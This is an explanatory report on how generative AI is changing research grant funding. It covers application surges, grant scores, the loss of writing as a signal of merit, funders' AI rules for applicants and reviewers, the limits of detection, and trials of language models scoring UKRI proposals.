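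| Marie Skłodowska-Curie 2025 | 17,066 | 1,610 | 9.6% |
| Marie Skłodowska-Curie 2026 | 21,627 | about 1,740 (estimate) | about 8% |
| ERC Starting Grants 2025 | 3,928 | | 12.2% |
| ERC Starting Grants 2026 | 4,807 | 421 | 8.8% |
| ERC Starting Grants 2027 | 7,710 | 373 (planned) | 4.8% |

The fellowship success rates come from Times Higher Education's *‘Brutal’ success rate for European postdoctoral fellowships* (2026) and Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded*, which differ slightly for 2024. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) reports that the 2026 call drew more applications than any other in the 40 years of EU research programmes. The Commission first expected to fund about 1,600 of these applications from a budget of €399 million. According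 to its *Over €210 million boost for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions* (2026), it then raised the budget to €434 million, which would pay for about 1,740 at the same cost per fellowship.

The extra money hardly changes an applicant's odds, but reviewers have much more work. At two or three reviews per proposal, the 4,561 additional applications in 2026 need roughly 9,000 to 14,000 more reviews.

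Amanda Crowfoot, secretary general of the European University Association, has questioned whether preparing a Starting Grant application is still worth the time and money if the success rate drops below 5%. At 4.8%, an applicant with average chances who spends 30 days writing breaks even only if the grant is worth about 620 days of work. It may be worth that much to some researchers, since a Starting Grant pays €1.5 million over five years and can establish a career. Many others will apply only if they can write the proposal much faster, which makes AI close to a necessity for them.

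UKRI's totals are harder to interpret because its two series count different applications. The doubling of applications between 2017-18 and 2024-25 comes from the series UKRI published in 2025. UKRI's *Statistical Publication*, which covers one more year, leaves out ineligible business applications and programmes that UKRI runs for other organisations. By this narrower count, applications rose by 35%, from 17,925 in 2019-20 to 24,172 in 2025-26.

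The same release shows that the success rate may have little to do with AI. UKRI assessed 28,177 applications in 2023-24 and 19,082 in 2025-26, yet the success rate fell from 27% to 19% because awards dropped faster, from 7,606 to 3,567. UKRI had paused some funding calls and begun to commit less money in advance. Earlier growth in applications also had causes unrelated to AI. Innovate UK decided in 2019 to support more small firms with high growth potential, and by 2024-25 it received over half of all UKRI applications in the older series.

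### How much of the rise AI caused

Rees and Wilsdon believe that AI accounts for a significant part of the increase, because it began soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They also accept, in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), that nobody can yet say exactly how much of the change in application numbers is due to AI. The timing fits only loosely, since the steepest growth in their survey came in 2025, more than two years after the release. Applicants may have needed time to adopt the tools, which also improved a great deal. But US research funding became much less secure in 2025, which may also explain some of the growth.

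Growth in applications varied widely between funders, which is another reason for caution. Applications to the British Academy grew by 14% and those for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships by 142%, although both sets of applicants had the same AI tools. Some other difference between the schemes must explain most of that gap.

The European Commission attributes the rise in fellowship applications to applicants from abroad. About half of the 2025 applications came from researchers based outside the EU, according to its *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). Applications from the US rose by 185% to 998, which is only about 650 of that year's 6,700 extra applications, although researchers leaving the US attract the most attention. In Germany, the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation also received at least 20% more postdoctoral applications in 2025,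 and Naddaf (2025) reports that India and China accounted for the largest share of the rise.

However, growth in applications from abroad does not rule out an AI effect. AI reduces the effort of writing most for people who find it hard to write a long proposal in English. Many of them work outside Europe, so the same applicant can be evidence for both explanations.

For the 2027 call, the ERC opened Starting Grants to researchers in the first ten years after their PhD. Previously, they could apply only from two to seven years after it. Ufuk Avrupa's *ERC 2027 StG* (2026) notes that the Starting Grant window now partly overlaps with that of the Consolidator Grants for mid-career researchers, so some researchers may have switched schemes.

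A rough calculation suggests that the wider window mattered a lot. Starting Grant applications had grown by 22% the year before. Another 22% would have brought about 5,900 applications in the 2027 call, so about 1,800 of the 2,900 additional applications are beyond the earlier trend. The ERC's Advanced Grants, for established researchers, are further evidence of this. The ERC did not widen eligibility for them in 2026, and ERC (2026) reports that applications rose by only 3.9% that year, although AI tools had improved. However, Advanced Grant applications had risen by about 31% the year before, and applications for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups, rose by 34% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). So demand was growing quickly even where the rules had stayed the same.

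Tighter budgets lower success rates directly. They also increase applications, because researchers who lose national funding turn to European schemes. The ERC cut the Starting Grant budget from €705 million to €594 million. If it had still funded 421 projects, the 2027 success rate would have been 5.5% instead of 4.8%, so the cut explains about a sixth of the fall from 8.8%.

Demand has risen since 2022 at funders with different rules and budgets, so AI probably caused a substantial part of the general growth. It probably caused less than half of the ERC's 60% jump. For the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, the published figures are not enough to estimate AI's share, even roughly.

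### What data would separate the causes

Funders already have most of the information they need. The ERC knows when each applicant finished a PhD, so it can count how many Starting Grant applicants would have been ineligible under the old rule. After the next Consolidator Grant call, it can also count how many switched schemes. The Commission could compare growth in fellowship applications by country of residence over several years. A rise that began in 2023 in countries with stable research budgets would be hard to attribute to cuts.

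Funders could also count applicants separately from applications. A wider eligibility window brings in new people, but when proposals take less work to write, the same people should also apply more often, to more funders and in fields where they have little track record. To check this, funders would need to match applicants across their databases, because a researcher who sends one proposal to each of four funders looks like an ordinary applicant to each of them.

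Another test is to compare schemes by the length of proposal they require. If applications increased because AI made them easier to write, they should have grown most in schemes that require long documents and least in schemes that ask for a page or two, after accounting for changes in budgets and eligibility. Finally, funders could ask a random sample of applicants how many hours they spent and whether they would have applied without AI. Answers to the second question may be inaccurate, but answers to the first would replace guesses about c with a measurement.

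None of these tests would show whether the additional projects are any good. Rees and Wilsdon report that the share of applications below the quality threshold has fallen since 2018, but AI can improve a proposal without improving the project it describes.

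## What AI writing does to the information in a proposal

Reviewers have to infer a project's merit from the proposal's content, such as a sound plan or convincing pilot data, and from how well it is written. Good writing has been evidence of merit because it used to take knowledge and effort, but AI lets applicants produce it with much less of either.

### Writing as a signal

In economics, a signal is an action that takes effort or money and reveals a hidden quality. The idea goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence on why employers value education. Stafford explains in *When trusted signals collapse* that a signal stays reliable only if it takes more effort or money from people who fake the quality than from people who have it.

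Suppose a careful, specific proposal raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points compared with a hasty one, and the grant is worth 200 working days to the applicant. Taking care is worth 20 days of work. A researcher with a well-developed project may need only 10 extra days to write the careful version, because the arguments and pilot data already exist. A researcher with a vague idea may need 30, because they must first work out the project. Only the researcher with the developed project makes the effort, so even a reviewer who cannot judge every detail can take a careful proposal as a sign of a developed project.

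If AI cuts both times to a tenth, the two researchers need 1 day and 3 days. The one with the vague idea still needs three times as long, but both times are now so far below 20 days that both researchers write careful proposals. Reviewers can then no longer tell from the care in a proposal which researcher has the vague idea.

AI can draft a plausible research plan, but it cannot supply the pilot data, laboratory and partners that the applicant still needs. How much information reviewers lose therefore depends on how much they relied on signs of effort rather than on facts that are hard to invent.

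### What happened to cover letters

The clearest test of this theory comes from online hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on Freelancer.com between 2021 and mid-2024. Applicants name a price and write a short letter. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score each letter from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely it fitted the job, and measured each applicant's effort as the time between opening the advertisement and applying.

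Before ChatGPT, improving a cover letter by one standard deviation raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on their letters tailored them better to the job and, if hired, were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. In 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15, and letter scores no longer predicted how well the worker would do the job. Among letters written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

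The letters' average score rose from 5.2 to 7.5, and the standard deviation rose from 3.0 to 4.6, so the letters did not all become alike. Employers could still tell good letters from bad ones, but they could no longer learn much about the workers from the difference.

To estimate the effect, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without any informative letters. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures assume that letters tell employers nothing about ability, but real employers still gave better letters some weight.

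Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the correlation between well-fitted letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the AI tool was introduced on the same platform. Employers relied more on work histories instead, much as Trattner and LaRosa expect grant panels to rely on past delivery.

AI writing probably removes a smaller share of the information in grant proposals than in application letters. Before ChatGPT, the average applicant on the platform spent only about a minute and a half reading the advertisement and writing the letter, so the letter showed little except effort. A grant proposal contains far more that a specialist can check.

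### Higher scores, compressed scores and similar ideas

AI could change the scores and the proposals in several ways, which do different amounts of harm.

If AI raises every proposal's score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the same projects win. The only difference is that a fixed quality threshold no longer excludes many proposals.

Score compression, the bunching of scores in a narrow band, is more serious if reviewers' errors stay as large as before. In the earlier example, each proposal gets three reviews, each with a reliability of 0.24, and the funder supports the top 10%. If AI halves the differences in merit that reviewers can see, the reliability of one review falls to 0.07, and the average merit of the funded projects falls from 1.22 to 0.77 standard deviations above the average application.

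AI could also make the proposed ideas more like those funders have supported before. Better reviewing cannot fix this, because even a perfect panel can only fund what people propose. The shift would do the most harm in fields where a few unusual projects account for most of the value.

The cover letters show that writing can lose its information even when scores do not bunch together, so a funder cannot use the distribution of its scores alone to judge how much information has been lost.

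### Scores in the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships

The strongest evidence that grant scores have changed comes from the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships. Experts score each proposal out of 100, and the Commission rejects anything below 70. In *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, Bulla and Mikula (2026) report that about 5% of proposals in the latest call scored below 70, down from about 20% in previous years. They attribute this to AI-assisted writing, which they argue has separated the form of a proposal from its scientific substance.

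The European Commission's figures confirm the change. In its 2025 score table, about 6% of all eligible proposals fell below the threshold and about 46% scored 90 or more. In the main physics competition, 51% of proposals scored at least 90, compared with 18.5% in the 2019 table.

The Commission also gives a certificate, the Seal of Excellence, to unfunded proposals that score 85 or more. The counts below come from the European Commission's *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to high-quality Postdoctoral Fellowships proposals* (2023) and *MSCA Seal of Excellence awarded to 9,847 outstanding postdoctoral researchers* (2026), and from UKRO's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2024 Call Results Announced*.

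| Call | Proposals | Unfunded proposals scoring 85 or more | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,044 | 1,607 | 23% |
| 2024 | 10,360 | 2,939 | 28% |
| 2025 | 17,066 | 9,847 | 58% |

A lower success rate leaves more good proposals unfunded, which explains part of the jump. But among all proposals, funded and unfunded, the share scoring 85 or more still rose from about 45% in 2024 to 68% in 2025.

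As a result, tiny differences in score now decide which proposals win. Science|Business reported that bids scoring as high as 97 went unfunded. In physics, the lowest winning score rose from 91.4 in 2019 to 97 in 2025, which narrowed the range of winning scores from almost nine points to three. The lower success rate explains part of this change. About 160 physics proposals reached 97 in 2025, and nearly 90 more scored between 96 and 97. With reviewers as inconsistent as those in the earlier studies, a one-point gap is almost no evidence that one project is better than another.

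### Whether AI or the applicants changed

The Commission attributes the growth in applications to researchers based outside the EU, but even if these newcomers were better, that could not fully explain why a smaller share of proposals scored below 70. If 20% of the roughly 10,200 eligible proposals in 2024 fell below 70, about 2,000 were weak. In 2025 only about 1,000 were, although the total had grown by 65%. Even if every additional proposal had been strong, 2,000 weak ones would have made up 12% of the 16,836 total, twice the actual share. Either many weak applicants stayed away, which seems unlikely in a record year, or similar applicants got better scores.

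AI may have improved the proposals, but reviewers may also have become more generous. A 65% increase in proposals means many more reviews, and probably many new reviewers who do not know how the scale was used in the past. Some reviewers may have used AI, which could have compressed the scores further.

The timing is also odd if writing tools caused the change. Munger, in *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, describes Bulla and Mikula's data as very consistent from 2018 to 2024, with a jump in 2025. Applicants already had ChatGPT for the 2023 and 2024 calls, so gradual adoption should have raised scores gradually. Perhaps the tools only became good enough to write a convincing proposal around 2025, but a change in reviewing that year would produce the same pattern.

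The differences between fields favour AI as the explanation. Munger notes that the change was largest in physics and smallest in the social sciences, which roughly matches the spread of AI vocabulary in US grants. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words that language models overuse and found that at the NSF they increased most in technology, computing and the mathematical and physical sciences, and least in the geosciences and the social and behavioural sciences.

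AI writing therefore probably explains much of the jump, but the published figures don't separate its effect from that of changes in reviewing. The Commission could separate them by asking one group of reviewers to score a mixed sample of proposals from 2022 and 2025 without telling them the year of each. If the 2025 proposals still scored much higher, the difference would come from the text rather than the reviewers.

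Even that would not prove Bulla and Mikula's claim that a proposal's form no longer reflects its substance. Some applicants may have used AI to find gaps in their plans, in which case their proposals, and possibly their projects, really are better. Testing the claim requires results from the funded projects, and the 2025 fellows have only just begun their work.

### Whether AI pulls ideas towards earlier grants

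Qian and colleagues provide the best evidence on the ideas in proposals. They studied about 1,600 confidential proposals to the NSF and 4,100 to the NIH from 2021 to 2025, as well as 57,000 NSF and 74,000 NIH grants.

The researchers estimate AI use by finding the mix of human-written and AI-modified sentences that best fits an abstract's words. Their two reference points are abstracts from 2021 and AI rewrites of those abstracts.

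The researchers then measure how distinctive each abstract is. A language model trained on scientific texts turns each abstract into a list of numbers, and texts about similar research get similar numbers. They calculate the abstract's average distance from everything the same agency funded in the previous year, then rank each year's abstracts from 0 (most conventional) to 100 (most distinctive).

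Abstracts with more AI text were less distinctive in all four datasets. Among funded grants, going from low AI use (the 25th percentile) to high use (the 75th) was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 points on a 100-point ranking at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. This is a small shift for one proposal, but it matters more if most proposals shift in the same direction.

The comparison is between proposals by the same researcher, so the difference cannot simply reflect less original people using more AI. Style alone does not seem to explain it either, because Qian and colleagues found that the AI-rewritten abstracts from 2021 were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals. The ideas themselves probably differed.

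At the NIH, proposals with high AI use were also about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded, which is a fifth more if the usual chance is around 20%. The study found no significant link at the NSF, but with only 1,600 proposals it could easily have missed a modest one. NIH grants with more AI text produced about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but no more papers among the most cited 5%. In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), Qian suggests that NIH reviewers may favour incremental projects that reliably yield several papers, and that AI helps proposals fit that pattern. Qian calls this speculation. Plainer writing probably doesn't explain the higher funding rate, because abstracts with more AI text scored worse on a standard readability formula.

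These are correlations. The main alternative explanation, which is plausible, is that researchers use AI heavily for routine projects and write adventurous ones by hand. AI use would then go with conventional ideas, and perhaps with better odds at the NIH, without causing either. The confidential proposals also come from only two universities. The results depend somewhat on the detector. Versions built with Claude and Llama models gave broadly the same results, but one built with Google's Gemini showed no significant link between AI use and distinctiveness. Qian and colleagues think this is because the Gemini model is newer than many of the abstracts.

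Detectors based on vocabulary will probably become less useful. Naser tracked a fixed list of 68 words and phrases in 221,425 funded abstracts from late 2017 to mid-2026. After ChatGPT's release, these terms became 52% more frequent at the NSF, 27% at the NIH and 54% at UKRI, while abstracts and sentences stayed about the same length. In 2026 their frequency fell well below its peak at the NSF and UKRI but kept rising at the NIH. Naser warns that the fall may not mean less AI use, since newer models may use fewer of these words and writers may have learned to avoid them. Funders therefore cannot reliably correct scores for AI use, and findings like those of Qian and colleagues apply mainly to the tools of a few years ago.

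### What the full text was worth before AI

AI writing can only remove information that reviewers were using. In 2018, the Dutch Research Council tested whether reviewers use the proposal text, in a competition for early-career grants of €800,000 in the social sciences and humanities. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) describes how the council recruited a second set of 41 panellists for the first round. Twenty received the usual material, and 21 received only the applicant's CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research. The regular panellists, who read everything, scored the same 182 applications.

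If the full text is informative, two panellists who have both read it should agree more often than two panellists when only one has. Pairs agreed on which of two applications was better 58.9% of the time when both had read the full text and 55.2% of the time when only one had. Guessing would give 50%. If the text made no difference, a gap as large as 3.7 points would arise by chance about 43% of the time. Measured by the average difference between two panellists' scores, agreement was slightly better when one of them had not read the full text.

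Panellists who had all read the proposals also barely agreed about them. When they scored the quality of the proposed research, they put two applications in the same order 53.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reliability of about 0.1. When they scored the applicants' CVs, they agreed on the order 59.7% of the time.

This suggests the full text held little shared information for AI to destroy. But the experiment was small. Under the normal model, 58.9% and 55.2% correspond to correlations of about 0.28 and 0.16 between panellists, a difference that would matter if it were real. The panellists without the full text still had the summary, which AI can also polish. The experiment also covered only a first selection round for individual career grants, where the CV counts for a lot. Simsek and colleagues note that the text may matter more for collaborative projects or in later rounds with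 specialist reviewers.

### Removing a penalty on poor writers

Some of the information that AI removes may have been misleading. *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications*, a linguistic analysis of proposals and CVs, found that several features of the writing raised panel scores and therefore the chance of funding, although they explained only a moderate part of the differences. A strong researcher who writes awkward English, or has never learned to write for a panel, may lose to a weaker one who writes well. Averaging several reviews does not correct this mistake, because the reviewers share it.

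Many universities already sell or provide training and support staff to help applicants. Strupler (2026), in *The MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 Evaluation Report*, calculates that success rates ranged from 6% for applications hosted in Ireland to over 12% in Switzerland, Austria and Belgium, and interprets the differences as a sign of unequal support, though differences in the strength of research institutions could also explain them. If support matters, AI gives some of it to applicants whose universities cannot afford it. In an earlier version of their study of cover letters, Cui and colleagues found that the weakest writers improved most.

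In the same example, with three reviews and the top 10% funded, suppose that a quarter of the variation reviewers agree on comes from differences in writing, and that AI removes those differences entirely.

| What the differences in writing reflected | Average merit of funded projects before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merit | 1.22 | 0.98 |
| Writing skill unrelated to merit | 1.06 | 1.13 |

If the differences in writing reflected only writing skill, AI improves the selection a little, but if they reflected merit, the harm is more than three times as large as that improvement. On these assumptions, AI improves the selection only if less than about a fifth of the variation in writing reflected merit.

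Evidence from cover letters suggests that only some qualities of an application carry useful information. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com placed no measurable value on general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. They valued only signs that the worker had understood the particular job. If grant reviewers behave similarly, using AI to correct an applicant's English loses the funder no useful information, but using it to work out why the project suits the call does, and a single prompt can do both.

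AI can remove the penalty on poor writers only if most applicants use it, and the estimates by Qian and colleagues suggest that many so far do not. If the NIH advantage is real and AI caused it, reviewers there have for now shifted some of the penalty from weak writers to people who write without AI.

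## What funders' rules on generative AI allow

Many funders try to distinguish between applicants using AI to correct their English and using it to work out the case for a project. Funders' rules for reviewers are separate and usually stricter, and some funders have begun to say how their own staff may use AI.

### Applicants

UKRI lets applicants use AI for most purposes. It expects them to disclose "substantive" use, such as developing hypotheses, comparing literature or generating an abstract, and promises that this will not affect the assessment. They need not disclose using AI to translate text, improve their English or reduce the word count. They may not generate a whole section "without human involvement", but this excludes very little. Even Adrian Barnett's two-hour test proposal would probably comply, because Barnett supplied the idea and the prompts.

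The NIH is stricter. Under a 2025 notice, NOT-OD-25-132, it does not regard an application as the applicant's original ideas if AI "substantially developed" the whole or any section of it, according to UMass Lowell's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. The NIH (2025) explained that some researchers had submitted large numbers of applications, possibly with AI's help, and the same notice limited applications per person. Applicants may still use AI for limited tasks, but "substantially" is hard to interpret. A researcher who designs a study and has AI turn the notes into a methods section could reasonably argue either that AI substantially developed the section or that it didn't.

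Other funders mainly ask applicants to be open about using AI. The US National Science Foundation encourages disclosure but does not require it, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026). The health research charity Wellcome requires a declaration, except for help with language. The German Research Foundation (DFG) asks which models the applicant used, for what purpose and how much, and also exempts grammar checks and translation, according to its *AI in Proposal Preparation*. The ERC (2023, last updated March 2026) treats AI like help from another person and holds the applicant solely responsible for the result. Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, which funds visiting researchers, requires no disclosure. In *The use of generative AI* (2025), it compares AI with word processing and machine translation.

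NLnet, a Dutch foundation that funds open internet technology, used to let applicants use AI if they documented it. On 20 October 2026, NLnet (2026) banned AI for writing proposals, except to meet accessibility needs. Its strategy director, Michiel Leenaars, described "an avalanche of additional proposals lacking maturity and relevance" and said that proposals involving AI were generally of much lower quality.

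NLnet has processed thousands of applications since it introduced the earlier rule, so its experience deserves some weight. But it gave no figures, and it could identify AI use only when applicants declared it or made it obvious. It would have counted skilled users who kept quiet as non-users. At the NIH, proposals with more AI text were slightly more likely to be funded. Perhaps AI leads many careless newcomers to apply to a small technology funder like NLnet, while at the NIH it mostly helps researchers who would have applied anyway.

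### Reviewers

Since June 2023, the NIH has banned reviewers from using generative AI to analyse proposals or write critiques. Other funders have since decided which kinds of AI help to accept. The ERC published detailed guidance in March 2026, and the DFG and the Australian Research Council (ARC) both relaxed earlier restrictions in April 2026.

| Funder | Polish the wording of a review | Turn the reviewer's notes into a review | Enter proposal text into a secure AI system |
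|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | No, except approved accessibility tools | No | No |
| UKRI | Yes | No, beyond refining the language | No |
| ARC | Yes | No, only a drafted review | No permitted use requires it |
| ERC | Yes | Only with a secure tool, and without new judgements | Only under a contract that protects the data, and never to summarise or assess the proposal |
| DFG | Yes | Yes, with disclosure | Yes, with disclosure |

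The ARC's rules come from ARC (2026), the ERC's from *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026) and the DFG's from *Guideline on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Review Process* (2026). The DFG and the ERC let reviewers use AI to search for literature on a proposal's topic. UKRI lets applicants use AI to compare the literature, but reviewers may not use it to check that comparison.

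Even the DFG allows AI only a supporting role in review. Reviewers must reach every substantive judgement themselves, and any notes they give an AI model must already make the review's conclusions clear. Similarly, under the *Revised policy on use of generative artificial intelligence in grant applications* (2026) from NHMRC, Australia's medical research funder, AI can help reviewers with practical tasks, but judgement remains with experts.

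The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), revised in October, are non-binding advice to the whole research community, and funders' own rules take precedence over them. Their core principles include accountability, disclosure and "non-negotiable" confidentiality.

### Why reviewers have less freedom

Funders give three main reasons for these restrictions, and each justifies a different set of rules.

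Funders' first concern was confidentiality. Proposals contain unpublished ideas and data, and NIH warned in *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* (2023) that nobody can guarantee where online AI tools send or store what users enter. This is a strong reason to keep proposals out of public chatbots but a much weaker one to ban AI altogether, because a reviewer can run a model on a computer that sends nothing elsewhere. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on real UKRI proposals this way. The DFG accepts models run locally, as well as university systems and commercial services whose contracts exclude reuse of the data.

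The second reason is responsibility. The ERC regards understanding the whole proposal as the reviewer's job, so it forbids reviewers to have AI summarise a proposal in place of reading it, even on their own computers. Reviewers also may not edit an AI-written first draft of a review or ask a model whether their review misses anything important, because deciding what matters is part of judging a proposal.

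The third reason is the value of each reviewer's own view. UKRI says it values assessors' "unique perspectives". These matter because averaging reviews helps only if the reviewers make different mistakes. In the earlier example, the funded projects had an average merit of 1.22 with three reviews and 0.86 with one. If all three reviewers copied their scores from one model that judged as well as a typical reviewer, the average merit would fall back to 0.86, and the funder would wrongly believe it had three separate opinions.

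Real reviewers wouldn't rely on AI that completely, so the loss would be smaller. The argument also applies only to some uses. Polishing a finished review doesn't change the score, but reviewers who all read the same model's summary will all miss what it left out. The DFG adds that AI may rate proposals that build on established approaches above ones that break with them. If so, these shared errors would hurt unusual projects most.

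### What the restrictions cost

Applicants can therefore write faster with AI, while most reviewers cannot read and judge any faster than before. Thorne and colleagues warn that this could lead to either worse reviews or slower decisions. They say AI is strictly prohibited for reviewers, which is an overstatement now that the DFG permits some uses and several funders allow help with language.

The permitted uses, however, do not save reviewers enough time to keep up with the growth in applications. Suppose a review takes six hours, four to read and think and two to write. If AI halves the writing time, the review takes five hours, and the same reviewers can do 20% more reviews. Applications to the 12 funders in the RoRI survey rose by 57% in three years. AI could save more time by summarising or assessing proposals, but those uses are the most likely to lead different reviewers to make the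 same mistakes. Funders could save some of the writing time without AI. The ERC, for example, tells reviewers that it would rather receive their bullet points than have AI expand them.

Strict rules may also lead reviewers to hide their use of AI. A reviewer who is short of time and willing to break a ban will probably use the handiest tool, likely a public chatbot. This is the worst outcome for confidentiality, and the funder does not know which reviews to treat with caution. The DFG instead relies on disclosure. Since 16 April 2026, its reviewers have had to state with each review whether they used AI to prepare it, according to the DFG's *Artificial Intelligence in the Review Process* (2026). Applicants give up some control over their text under this arrangement, because they must consent to AI processing in order to apply.

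### What funders allow themselves

Seven UK organisations, including UKRI, Wellcome and Cancer Research UK, clarified their own use of AI in June 2026. In Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, they say they may use AI tools to process applications if the tools have passed a security assessment and protect the data. They also say they will not put confidential applications into public tools or use generative AI to make funding decisions, and that humans oversee the final decisions. The previous version of the statement, from 2023, did not cover funders' own use of AI.

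The same statement forbids reviewers to enter applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews, citing confidentiality. The funders could address that concern by giving reviewers access to the secure tools their staff use. The reason for treating the two groups differently therefore has to be that the funders want reviewers to exercise judgement and staff to do administration.

That distinction is clear when software checks a page limit but much less clear when it picks out weak proposals, because a rejected applicant has received a funding decision whatever the funder calls the step. The statement does not define "process", so it leaves open how much screening AI may do before a person has to look. That question became important three months later, when the CRANE network used AI to reject half its applicants.

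German funders also allow themselves some use of generative AI. The DFG's head office must follow the same guideline as its reviewers. The Humboldt Foundation is exploring whether AI can supply extra information for its selection decisions, but rules out replacing human specialists with it.

### Whether funders can detect AI writing

UKRI may reject an application, ban the applicant indefinitely and reclaim unspent money if it upholds a misconduct allegation over AI use. According to CITI Program, a research ethics training provider, the NIH can withhold future awards or terminate a grant, and says it uses AI-detection technology.

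Researchers can estimate AI use quite well across thousands of texts. Qian and colleagues did so with many words at once, but a single word is enough to show the principle. Suppose a word appears in 1% of proposals that people wrote alone and in 5% of those that AI helped to write. If it appears in 3% of this year's proposals, the share written with AI's help is

(3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 50%

With 10,000 proposals, chance typically moves this estimate by only about 4 percentage points, because random differences in word choice average out. The estimate still depends on the 1% and 5% figures being right, and they become outdated as models and writers change.

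Errors don't average out for a single proposal. In this example, 97% of proposals don't contain the word, and its absence barely changes the chance that AI helped, from 50% to 49%. If the word does appear, the chance rises to 83%, so about one in six proposals containing it were written without AI help.

A real detector examines the whole text and does better, but when few applicants break the rules, many of those it flags can still be innocent. Suppose 500 of 10,000 applicants break a funder's rule. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 450 offenders and 190 innocent people, so about three in ten accusations would be false.

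A perfect detector would not solve the problem either, because it would identify AI wording, while most of the rules concern who did the thinking. A researcher who writes a proposal in Portuguese and translates it with AI follows UKRI's rules, although AI chose every English word. Someone who takes the whole idea from a chatbot and rewrites it in their own words leaves little for a detector to find. The Humboldt Foundation concluded that detecting AI text is "neither expedient nor feasible", partly because any reliable software would soon be out of date.

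A detector would suit NLnet's ban on AI writing better because the ban is about wording. But NLnet would still have to apply the detector to individual proposals, and the ban allows some AI text for accessibility.

### What disclosure and other checks can achieve

Disclosure rates are a poor measure of AI use. Four in five Innovate UK applicants use AI in some way, but funders that exempt language help from disclosure will record a far lower share. Applicants also consider the consequences of disclosing. UKRI does not penalise disclosure, but an NIH applicant who discloses that AI substantially developed a section admits to breaking the rules. Stricter rules therefore tend to make disclosures less reliable.

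The ARC now asks its assessors about AI use and forbids nearly all of it except help with grammar and readability. DFG reviewers can admit to much more without getting into trouble, so the DFG's records of AI use in review will probably be more accurate than the ARC's.

Some reviewers may have used AI where they should not. Research Professional News' *Use of generative artificial intelligence by grant assessors could “compromise integrity”* reported that in 2023 several applicants for Australian grants believed AI had partly written their assessments. The ARC issued a complete ban that July. These suspicions do not show how common the practice was.

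Funders could learn more by applying the method for large bodies of text to their reviews. The NIH would be the easiest place to start, because its ban covers even writing a critique. If AI wording in its reviews had risen clearly since 2022, approved accessibility tools could explain only a little of the rise. The result would show whether the ban works, though it would not identify individual offenders.

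Weak evidence can still justify mild measures. If the ARC suspects that an assessor used AI improperly, it removes that assessment. In the earlier model, losing one of three reviews lowers the reliability of the average from 0.49 to 0.39, which is a modest loss if the suspicion is wrong. Ending an innocent researcher's grant on the same evidence would do far more harm.

Checking the applicant is more practical than checking the text. UKRI bans generative AI in interviews, where applicants have to explain the project themselves. The Humboldt Foundation asks the host researcher how they came to know the applicant and the proposal, which may reveal how much of the work is the applicant's own. These checks take time, so they are easier to do for a shortlist than for every application.

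## How well AI scores and screens proposals

A language model could reduce thousands of applications to a shortlist much faster than reviewers can. The case for using one depends on how closely its scores match the merit of the proposals, and on what happens to good proposals it scores too low.

### How a language model scores a proposal

Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues tested AI scoring on UKRI proposals with a method that has four steps.

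1. The researchers write a prompt, the instructions that a model receives along with the text. Theirs told the model to act as an expert reviewer and listed UKRI's published criteria, such as whether the work is timely and whether the plan is feasible. They wrote a long and a short version.
2. They give the model the proposal and ask for a score.
3. They repeat the request with slightly different wording. Five wordings with each version of the instructions produced ten scores per proposal.
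4. They average the ten scores and rank the proposals by their averages.

Averaging repeated scores helps because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same proposal may get a 4 one time and a 5 the next. Four scores of 4 and one of 5 average 4.2, suggesting the proposal is slightly better than one that gets a 4 every time. Single scores can be very noisy. When Thorne and colleagues had a small model repeatedly score several versions of the same six proposals, only 14% of the variation came from differences between the versions. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging ten such scores would raise that share to about 62%. Averaging does not remove errors that the model makes in every run.

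The researchers use ranks because the raw AI scores are too high and too close together. In one UKRI call, the reviewers' scores averaged 4.34 with a standard deviation of 0.87, while the best model's averaged 4.73 with a standard deviation of 0.31. If both followed a normal distribution, the reviewers would score about 35% of proposals below 4, and the model only 1%. The order of the proposals can still be informative, but some will rank low even if all are strong, so a funder that rejects proposals by AI rank does not know how many of them were weak.

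### Agreement with UKRI's reviewers

Outside researchers can rarely run such tests, because funders keep unsuccessful proposals confidential. UKRI opened up its data to find out whether AI could ease the burden on reviewers, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. The study covered 2,267 proposals from four 2023 calls, two run by the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) and two by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Thelwall and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, inside a secure UKRI system with no internet access.

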